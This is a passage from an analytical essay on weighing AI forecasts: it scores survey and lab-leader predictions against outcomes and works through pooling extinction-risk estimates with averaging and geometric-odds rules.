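The comparison has limits. Shuttle engineers could count past failures, and one NASA safety officer had records of 121 in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, but AI engineers have no comparable record for extinction. The incentives also differ. NASA's managers needed the shuttle to look safe, while lab leaders attract money by making AI look powerful, and some volunteer alarming figures. Samuel Marks has said that senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried than junior ones, which is the reverse of what Feynman found at NASA.

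The shuttle comparison therefore applies better to the claim "our AI is safe" than to the claim "AI may kill everyone". A minister who wants to know whether a particular model is safe should ask the people who tested it, without the chief executive or their managers in the room, and should also ask testers the company doesn't pay.

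## Compare the forecasting records

Anyone can check a dated prediction once the date has passed, which makes forecasting records easier to judge from outside than motives. Goldman thought past record might be the best evidence a layperson has about an expert, and both groups have begun to build one. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, presented the first AI Impacts survey. They pointed out that researchers expected many of its milestones within ten years, so events would show how reliable individual experts were. The researchers answered in May and June 2016, so those ten years have now passed.

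A researcher who gives 2026 as the even-odds year for a milestone thinks it is as likely to arrive after that year as before it, so one milestone can't show that the forecast was wrong. Over many milestones, about half should arrive before their even-odds years and half after.

A fair check also needs milestones that were forecast for near dates, because forecasts for distant dates can so far be shown only to have underestimated progress, whoever made them. If researchers gave a machine even odds of doing a task by 2050, it may already have done it sooner than they expected, but nobody can say before 2050 that it came later than they expected.

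### Six milestones from the AI Impacts surveys

In the 2023 round, AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try. For the 2016 round, the year given below for a 50% chance is 2016 plus the median predicted wait.

| Milestone | Survey round | Even-odds year | Position in late 2026 | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
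| Play new levels of the game Angry Birds better than the best humans | 2016 | 2019 | Still not met in 2023 | Too fast |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Robots fold laundry, but apparently not at that speed | Probably too fast |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade and passes plagiarism checks | 2016 | 2026 | Met by about 2023 | Slightly too slow |
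| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | 2028 at the latest | Probably met by coding agents | Probably slightly too slow |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 | 2050 | Almost certainly met | Far too slow |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2016 | 2059 | Partly met | Probably far too slow |

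Some of these marks are judgement calls. The Putnam mark relies on a different contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad for school pupils, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open research problems by October 2026, but the survey's definition also requires the machine to routinely come up with the theorems itself.

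The Angry Birds result comes from Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which scored the 2016 survey in 2023. The researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. Asterisk called this accuracy "mind-boggling", which is a little generous. The article credits the researchers with predicting that AI would probably write history essays by 2023, but they had given even odds of that happening by 2026. The article also predates most of the surprises in mathematics.

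The researchers surveyed in 2016 were roughly right about how much AI would achieve in a decade, but they underestimated how far mathematics and language would get ahead of physical skills. They gave 20 of 32 milestones at least even odds within ten years. Ten of those 20 concern language or simple code, such as translation, transcription and answering factual questions, and few people would now dispute that machines can do most of them. Folding laundry and assembling any LEGO set were on the same list, but it is much more doubtful that machines can do those.

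The researchers made the same mistake, with much less excuse, in December 2024. According to Todd, the median researcher then expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd thinks the solution is probably right, but formal validation could take years. If it holds up, the forecast was about 28 years too late.

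Todd describes the survey as one of more than 1,000 researchers, but far fewer probably answered this question. In 2023 each respondent forecast four of 39 tasks. If AI Impacts kept that design, about 160 of the 1,580 respondents in the 2024 round gave a date. In 2016 only 45 people answered about the Putnam and 31 about publishable theorems. These groups were small, but their forecasts missed by far more than sampling error can explain.

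### A thirteen-year revision in one year

HLMI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score forecasts of its date, but we can check how stable they have been. The surveys' forecast moved one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues tested the shift among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, and found a difference that chance would produce about once in 10,000 tests.

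ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds, but researchers' forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing songs, hardly changed. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, the even-odds year moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. Yet researchers brought forward the automation of every human task by thirteen years. A date five years away has less room to move than one 37 years away, but the difference is still odd. The HLMI date looks more like a general impression of how AI is going than a conclusion from views about particular tasks.

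A forecast can also be tested before it comes due by checking whether its revisions follow a pattern. People who use all their evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will next change their minds. A researcher who expects to say 2047 next year should say 2047 now. If anything, the date should slip slightly later with each year that HLMI fails to arrive. Instead, the researchers' forecast moved earlier in 2022 and 2023, and then another five years earlier in the 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Three moves in one direction could be luck, but they are some reason to use a date slightly earlier than the published one.

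The date for full automation of labour looks worse. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Researchers can hardly have learned enough to justify both shifts. The headline date also depends on the choice of analysis. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the HLMI and full-automation answers, which would put the 2023 headline between 2047 and 2116.

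The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance has changed much less. It was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey. The year 2025 has passed without HLMI, an outcome the 2016 forecast implied was 90% likely.

Crudely extrapolating from past progress might have worked as well as asking researchers for a date. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, or by 2042. A year later, the researchers also gave 2042 as their even-odds year.

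### What lab leaders predicted

Lab leaders have never all answered the same questions, so their record depends on which statements someone chooses to check. The claims below include well-known failures, a sceptic's predictions and some that are still open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of them as missed: those by Hinton, Musk and Altman, and Amodei's claim about code.

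| Who and when | Claim | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI, with "a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025" | Around 2028 | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now", because AI would outperform them within five years | 2021 | Missed |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object moves with the table it sits on | None | Wrong by 2023 |
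| Yann LeCun, March 2024 | "No", in reply to Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year | End of 2025 | Right |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | Increasingly likely that "AI will superset the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the Ledger |
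| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |

The wording of a forecast affects how it should be scored. Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce, which is hard to get wrong. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant when he predicted that AI would write 90% of it. In October 2025 he said this was already true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, which is much less impressive than 90% of all the code in the world. Leaders who want credit for a prediction should specify such details before the deadline.

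LeCun badly underestimated what language models would learn from text. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions like his about the table. But he was right, and Musk wrong, about whether AI would surpass every individual human by the end of 2025. Sceptics outside the labs have also made bad predictions. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a forecast that Todd credits with anticipating the recent progress in mathematics. Todd reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy".

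By early September 2026, the Ledger had settled five of its 11 predictions and marked only one, about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, as correct. Todd, by contrast, thinks the company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well.

The Ledger and Todd differ partly because they score predictions differently. If a leader predicts something for December and it happens the following March, the Ledger records a miss, while Todd would count it as nearly right. The Ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. But Todd's rule is easy to satisfy. Scaled to Musk's one-year prediction, it would give him until the end of 2027. Todd also has a stake in the verdict, because critics accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that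 human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

Legg's prediction shows the danger of singling out forecasters who seem to have been right. For years he kept to 2028 while most researchers expected human-level AI decades later. Their forecasts have since moved towards his, but 2028 hasn't arrived. He also predicted in 2011 that an "impressive proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language would appear within eight years. DeepMind's Gato, which could caption images, hold a conversation and control a robot arm, came in 2022, so he was probably a few years early. People remember Legg's dates because he co-founded DeepMind, and a comparison of well-known forecasts would leave out a founder who expected human-level AI by 2015 and whose company failed.

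The best protection is to make the list before anyone knows the outcomes. *2025 in AI predictions* collects dated claims in their original wording from all kinds of people, such as the programmer Vector Taelin, who thought artificial general intelligence would more likely than not arrive in 2026. Scoring every lab leader on such a list would give a fairer result than scoring eight famous claims.

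### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which participants answered the same forecasting questions about risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part over four months. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on geopolitics.

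By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
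| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters did worse every time. The ratio shows how strongly each result favours the experts. One surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, explains most of each result, so the combined evidence is probably closer to a single ratio of between 2 and 4 than to the product of all four. Multiplying them would give odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts' view of AI was the better one, but only if the results were independent.

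Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Experts expected more from new technology in both fields, so their better results on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

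Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. A minister who can extend the trend in past progress should therefore hesitate before relying on one expert instead, however eminent.

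### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel so far

LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, began in June 2025 and has more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Of its 76 industry panellists, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip maker Nvidia. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, not much more than chance would produce. This suggests that working in the industry doesn't by itself make people expect much faster progress, though the 20 at those five companies could differ from the rest without changing the result.

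*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predict far less progress than lab leaders do when they say superintelligence is imminent. The first results suggest that the panel has underestimated AI capabilities.

| Question | Median expert | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
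| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or helps substantially, by 2040 | 60% chance | OpenAI's claim of September 2026, not yet validated |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming problems, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that experts seem to be substantially underestimating progress. But a reader points out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and four earlier models had already solved three between them, so the improvement was two problems.

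The task-length forecast is harder to excuse. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record was 1.5 hours until 8 May, when a new measurement doubled it and nearly reached the experts' forecast, more than seven months before the forecast date.

Todd, who sits on the panel, made the same kind of mistake. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He explains that after AI progress sped up in 2024, his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one, which has continued. Academics who worked on Stanford's AI100 study make a similar admission. In their view, few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*).

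Some recent forecasts were roughly accurate. At the start of 2025, people predicted that year's AI benchmark scores in a public survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The respondents chose to take part, so they probably follow benchmarks closely, and they were forecasting less than a year ahead.

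It can also be hard to agree on whether a forecasted event has happened. In early 2026 LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an analysis by the institute in July suggested AI had matched them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the study compared AI with a frozen set of human forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable.

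### The corrected 23%

LEAP's best-known comparison with lab leaders used a 23% figure for "rapid" progress by 2030 that was misreported as a probability. It is actually a predicted share of the panel's votes. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that a footnote in the original report described a different question, the probability that panellists would choose "rapid".

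A simple example shows how far the predicted vote can be from the expert's own probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway. Her best prediction of the vote is then:

(10% × 90%) + (90% × 15%) = 22.5%

Her answer would round to 23%, more than twice her real estimate of the chance of rapid progress. Other assumptions would make the answer too low. The question was also three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, so nobody can infer what the panel believed from the 23%.

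The institute corrected the wording but defended the design. It argued that people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the predictions. titotal accepts this but proposes also asking for the probability directly. The institute also argues that the mistake doesn't affect its main findings, and titotal agrees that one faulty question out of 18 doesn't discredit the report. The other questions still support the finding that experts expect less than lab leaders do. For example, the median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

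### From capabilities to catastrophe

The 2022 tournament is the only direct test of whether people who foresaw rapid progress should also be trusted most on extinction, and its results did not support the idea. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others, and the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero.

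This could change as more questions resolve. The tournament's next batch, due in 2030, includes whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. But even a clear win for the experts would mostly show that they were better at predicting capabilities, and predicting a benchmark score gives no practice at judging whether people would lose control of AI or regain it.

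Recent experience shows that AI's capabilities and its consequences can be only loosely connected. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, were right not to expect AI to have large effects on economic output or employment by now. Yet many of the same people had expected AI systems to take several years longer to become as capable as they are.

The passage of time won't settle the matter either. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts after an extinction, and a safe decade would provide little evidence about which forecaster was better. Suppose one person gives extinction within ten years a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and a reader finds them equally credible. If ten years pass safely, the first person had given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 90%. The reader should now favour the first by only 99 to 90, or about 52% to 48%, even though their extinction forecasts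 differed by a factor of ten.

Better progress forecasts should still affect some risk estimates. The results of 2025 and 2026 give people less reason to think disaster unlikely on the grounds that powerful AI is fifty years away and there is plenty of time to prepare. But someone who thought it unlikely because people would always notice a dangerous system and turn it off has no reason to change that estimate because of a mathematics score, which isn't evidence about whether people would do so.

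Forecasts about smaller harms would be a more relevant test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP panellists forecast losses from cybercrime, limited disasters involving AI, and whether a major government will restrict the release of a model. For many of these questions, they also say how their answers would change under particular scenarios for AI progress, which partly separates their views of the danger from their expectations of progress. Some of these questions should have answers within a few years, and a forecaster who does well on them will deserve more weight on catastrophic risk than one who predicted an AI gold medal in mathematics.

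## Combine the opinions in a worked example

A minister who hears 10% from the survey and 25% from a lab leader may need a single number for a cost-benefit calculation. Pooling produces one by combining the probabilities under a stated rule and stated weights. The weights have to be set separately, based mainly on what each group knows, how selection and incentives bias its views, and how accurate its past forecasts were. Disagreement about the weights quite often wouldn't change the decision, and the arithmetic can show whether it would.

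### Two rules and the case for each

Let *a* be the researchers' probability, *b* the builders' probability, and *w* the weight on the builders, from 0 to 1. The weighted average of probabilities, also called the linear pool, is:

*P* = (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *b*

The weighted geometric mean of odds, also called the logarithmic pool, uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333. If *A* and *B* are the two groups' odds, the pooled odds *O* and the pooled probability *P* are:

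*O* = *A*^(1 − *w*) × *B*^(*w*)

*P* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) introduces the problem using the example of a meteorologist whose three models put the chance of a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the average is 35% and the geometric rule gives 30.7%.

The average is exactly right when one of several descriptions of the situation is true and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge". If the probability of yes is 30% for the English city and 80% for the one in Massachusetts, and the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability of yes is 55%. Researchers and builders might disagree in this way if one group assumed that present methods lead to superhuman AI and the other assumed that they don't.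 *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar case for averaging when a layperson hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell which to trust. The average is 5.5%, whereas the geometric rule gives 3.2%.

The case for the geometric rule is that it averages the experts' evidence. Independent pieces of evidence add up on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and the rule takes an ordinary average on that scale. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) adds that the rule takes experts seriously when they give low probabilities. Suppose one expert says 20% and another says 1%, and the second then studies the matter further and lowers the figure to 0.01%. Even if the second expert had good reasons for the change, the average of the two probabilities hardly moves, from 10.5% to 10.0%, while the geometric result falls from 4.8% to 0.5%.

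The same sensitivity can be a weakness. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric result zero regardless of the other answers, unless one of them is 100%, in which case the rule gives no result. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers' answers to the survey's general question ranged from 0% to 100%, so nobody can apply the geometric rule to the individual answers without first altering some of them. The rule does work for two group figures such as 10% and 25%.

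Choosing the wrong rule of these two usually does little harm. Tammet and colleagues simulated people who bet repeatedly on pooled probabilities. In a setting where the average was correct, their results imply that someone who used the geometric rule would typically end 100 bets with about 13% less money than someone who used the average. Someone who multiplied the two experts' odds, as if each had independent evidence, would have less than 1/300 as much.

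### Pooling 10% and 25%

Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", whereas the other figure was for an extinction-level outcome. As a simplification, the calculation below treats both figures as estimates of the same outcome.

With equal weights, the geometric rule multiplies odds of 1/9 by odds of 1/3 to get 1/27, then takes the square root to get odds of 0.192. Dividing 0.192 by 1.192 gives a probability of 16.1%. The other results follow the same way.

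| Weight on the lab leader | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| 70% | 20.5% | 19.3% |

The two rules never differ by more than about one and a half percentage points here, because neither input is close to zero. The choice of survey figure matters much more. Replacing the median with the 18.3% mean that Portfolio reports raises the geometric result at a 30% builder weight from 13.4% to 20.2%. Increasing the lab leader's weight from 30% to 70% would add less, so how far to trust Amodei may matter less than which survey figure to use.

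The survey's mean is already a linear pool of the researchers' answers with equal weights, so for consistency, someone who prefers averaging between the groups should probably average within the survey too, and start from 18.3%. Starting from the median means using a different rule within the survey than between the groups. That choice needs a justification, such as the fact that a few extreme answers have little effect on the median.

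### When the weight changes the decision

Suppose a policy costs 15% as much as the loss it would prevent, so it pays for itself if the risk is above 15%. It would do so at the lab leader's estimate of 25% but not at the researchers' 10%. The break-even builder weight is the weight that makes the pooled probability 15%.

For the geometric rule, 15% means odds of 0.176, and the weight is:

*w* = ln(0.176 / 0.111) / ln(0.333 / 0.111) = 0.463 / 1.099 = 42%

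Under the geometric method, a minister should adopt the policy only if the lab leader gets more than about 42% of the weight. Under the average, the break-even weight is (15 − 10) / (25 − 10), or 33%. If the lab leader gets 40% of the weight, the average is 16.0%, which is above the 15% threshold for adopting the policy, while the geometric result is 14.7%, which is below it.

| The policy pays for itself if the risk is above | Break-even builder weight, geometric rule | Break-even builder weight, average |
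|---|---|---|
| 5% | None: adopt it at any weight | None: adopt it at any weight |
| 12% | 19% | 13% |
| 15% | 42% | 33% |
| 20% | 74% | 67% |
| 30% | None: reject it at any weight | None: reject it at any weight |

The weights matter only for policies with a threshold between 10% and 25%. Minor precautions, such as more research on AI safety or a requirement to report incidents, would presumably have thresholds far below 10%, so the minister could approve them without deciding whom to believe. Drastic ones, such as a long halt to all AI development, may have thresholds above 25%. If the minister uses the survey's mean, even the policy with a 15% threshold passes at any weight, because both 18.3% and 25% are above 15%.

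### Why 1,489 opinions may count as five

The 2024 round had 1,489 answers to the extinction questions. If every person counted equally, ten lab leaders would get less than 1% of the weight, and the pooled risk would stay at about 10%.

But as Goldman pointed out, agreement adds little when experts share their influences, and a formula can show how little. Suppose *n* people make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent opinions:

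effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,489 researchers count as about 5 independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, ten leaders count as about 1.8. Both correlations are assumptions, and they can't be estimated from the survey. A shared error shifts all the answers equally without changing their spread, so even the researchers' wide disagreement doesn't prove that their errors are independent.

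The effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, however large the group. With a correlation of 0.2 the limit is five, and 50 researchers already count as 4.6. A large sample still helps show what researchers think, because it reduces sampling error, but it adds very little evidence about whether they are right.

If the minister weights the groups by their effective numbers, the leaders get 27% rather than less than 1%. If all ten leaders agreed with Amodei's 25%, the geometric result would be 13.0%. Swapping the two groups' correlations would make the researchers count as 2.0 opinions and the leaders as 3.6, raising the leaders' weight to 64% and the result to 18.3%. The formula is a good argument against weighting by headcount, but a poor way to find the right weights, because it is sensitive to the correlations and assumes that one person in either group is as accurate as one in the other, which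 is a large part of what the minister is trying to judge.

Language models are an extreme case of shared sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 241 models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10.0% to the survey's general question. The middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. These models learn from much of the same public text, which probably includes articles about the survey. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, another assumed figure, all 241 would count as about 1.1 independent opinions, so a headline that 241 AI systems agree with the researchers would greatly overstate the evidence.

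### Mixing forecasts of dates

For dates, it is better to combine the chances of arrival by a given year than to combine the years. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. Suppose that a lab leader who, like Amodei, expects very capable AI by 2026 or 2027 gives HLMI a 70% chance by the same date. That number is assumed. With a builder weight of 30%, the mixture is:

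(0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 70%) = 28%

A builder weight of 50% would give 40%, and 70% would give 52%. Averaging suits this case because the two forecasts describe rival accounts of how AI will develop, and at most one can be right. The survey also averages individual researchers' forecasts. At the 30% weight, the geometric rule would give 21.7%, which is lower than the average.

Now suppose the minister averages the median years instead. The researchers' median is 2047, and the leader's might be 2026. With the same 30% weight on builders, the average is about 2041. Neither side believes this moderate-looking forecast, which would leave fifteen years to prepare. The leader thinks HLMI will probably arrive long before 2041, and the researchers think it probably won't have arrived by then.

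Averaging the years also makes different situations look alike. If the researchers said 2042 and the leader said 2039, the result would again be about 2041, but a minister could reasonably treat arrival by 2027 as a remote possibility, whereas in the original case the chance is more than one in four. The minister needs very different emergency plans for the two cases.

The mixture's own median is earlier than 2041. If the researchers' probability of HLMI rises steadily from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, and the leader is certain of HLMI by the mid-2030s, the mixture reaches 50% in about 2036. Even this median is best published alongside the chance of a much earlier arrival.

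The minister can also use the mixture to update the weights as time passes. The leader gave a 30% chance that 2027 would end without HLMI, and the researchers gave 90%. If it does end that way, multiplying each probability by its group's weight gives 0.3 × 30% = 9% for the leader and 0.7 × 90% = 63% for the researchers. The leader's new weight is then 9 / (9 + 63), or 12.5%. If HLMI arrives by then, the same method raises the leader's weight from 30% to 75%. Either result is evidence only about how well each group forecasts dates.

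### Other ways to set the weights

Many people would give the two groups equal weight, which is fair if nobody can say which group is better placed to know, and leaves little room for bias in choosing the weights. In the risk example, this gives 16.1% or 17.5%, depending on the rule. But the result also depends on whether groups or people are weighted equally. Weighting the groups equally makes one lab leader count as much as 1,489 researchers, but he would hardly affect the result if each person had equal weight. Adding specialists in AI risk as a third group would also cut each group's share from half to a third.

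Others would defer wholly to one group, which can be reasonable. If one weather forecaster has seen only yesterday's data and another has also seen today's, it is better to use the second forecast than to average the two. Likewise, someone who thinks founders and lab leaders know everything that researchers know, and more, should accept the 25% and ignore the survey. Pooling could also count the researchers' opinions twice, since a lab leader has probably read the survey and may have already allowed for it. Someone else might accept the survey's 10% alone because it has a known list of invitees and published questions. Either choice is consistent, but it requires confidence that the other group adds nothing, and each group knows some things that the other doesn't.

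A third option is to rely mainly on the arguments themselves and give both groups little weight. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would presumably prefer this to pooling, since they doubt that anyone has a sound basis for these probabilities. Suppose a minister studies the arguments, arrives at 2%, and gives that figure 80% of the weight and the two groups 10% each. The average is 5.1% and the geometric result is 3.1%. This method lets the minister revise the 2% when a particular argument fails. But most ministers consult experts because they can't assess the technical arguments, and this method gives the most weight to the person who knows least about them. It suits readers who have followed the debate closely but is hard to recommend to anyone else.

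Another option is to plan for scenarios instead of pooling the opinions, as Sarma and colleagues advise. They point out that two people who accept the same forecast can reasonably make different decisions if their aims, budgets and tolerance for risk differ. They recommend settling in advance which observable events would change the plan, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without help. This works well for deciding what to prepare for, but a minister who has to accept or reject a policy with a 15% threshold still has to judge whether the risk is above or below 15%.

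### Errors and which way they push

Double counting causes the largest error. If two groups started from the same estimate and then gathered separate evidence, the correct way to combine their estimates is to multiply their odds and divide once by the starting odds. If both started at 5%, estimates of 10% and 25% would combine to 41%, which is higher than either because each group would have found separate evidence of risk. But researchers and builders have read many of the same papers and used many of the same models, so much of that 41% would come from counting the same evidence twice.

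| Error | Which way it pushes the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating shared evidence as independent | Away from the starting estimate, so upwards if both groups are above it | 41%, against 16.1% from the geometric rule |
| Pooling answers to different questions | Upwards if the leader's question covers more outcomes | If only 15 of Amodei's 25 points concern extinction-level outcomes, 16.1% should be 12.3% |
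| Including only builders who name a figure | Probably upwards, since sceptics often decline to give one | Builders at 25% and 20% average 22.5%, but a third at 0.1% would lower that to 15.0% |
| Replacing an answer of 0% with a tiny number in the geometric rule | Downwards, by an arbitrary amount | Nine people say 10% and one says 0%: the result is 8.0% if the zero becomes 1%, and 3.4% if it becomes 0.0001% |
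| Moving the pooled figure further from 50% | Downwards for any risk below 50% | 16.1% becomes 7.8% |
| Choosing the weights after seeing the answer | Towards whatever the person wanted | 14.0% or 15.4%, either side of a 15% threshold |

The table's adjustment away from 50% multiplies the average log-odds by 1.5, which takes the pooled risk below both of the original figures. Tammet and colleagues note that multiplying by a number above 1 improved scores in forecasting tournaments. This helps when each forecaster holds only part of the evidence and therefore stays too close to 50%. Nobody has shown that researchers and lab leaders err in this way about extinction, so there is no good reason to apply the adjustment here.

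Choosing weights after seeing the result is the hardest error to detect, because the weights can still look moderate. An official who opposes the policy with the 15% threshold can give the lab leader 35% of the weight and report a risk of 14.0%. A colleague who supports it can choose 45% and report 15.4%. Both could defend their choice, and neither may realize they worked backwards. The simplest protection is to write down the weights and the reasons for them before anyone calculates the result, preferably with help from someone who doesn't know the threshold. The officials should then publish the break-even weight with the result, so that readers can see whether their own weights would change the decision.
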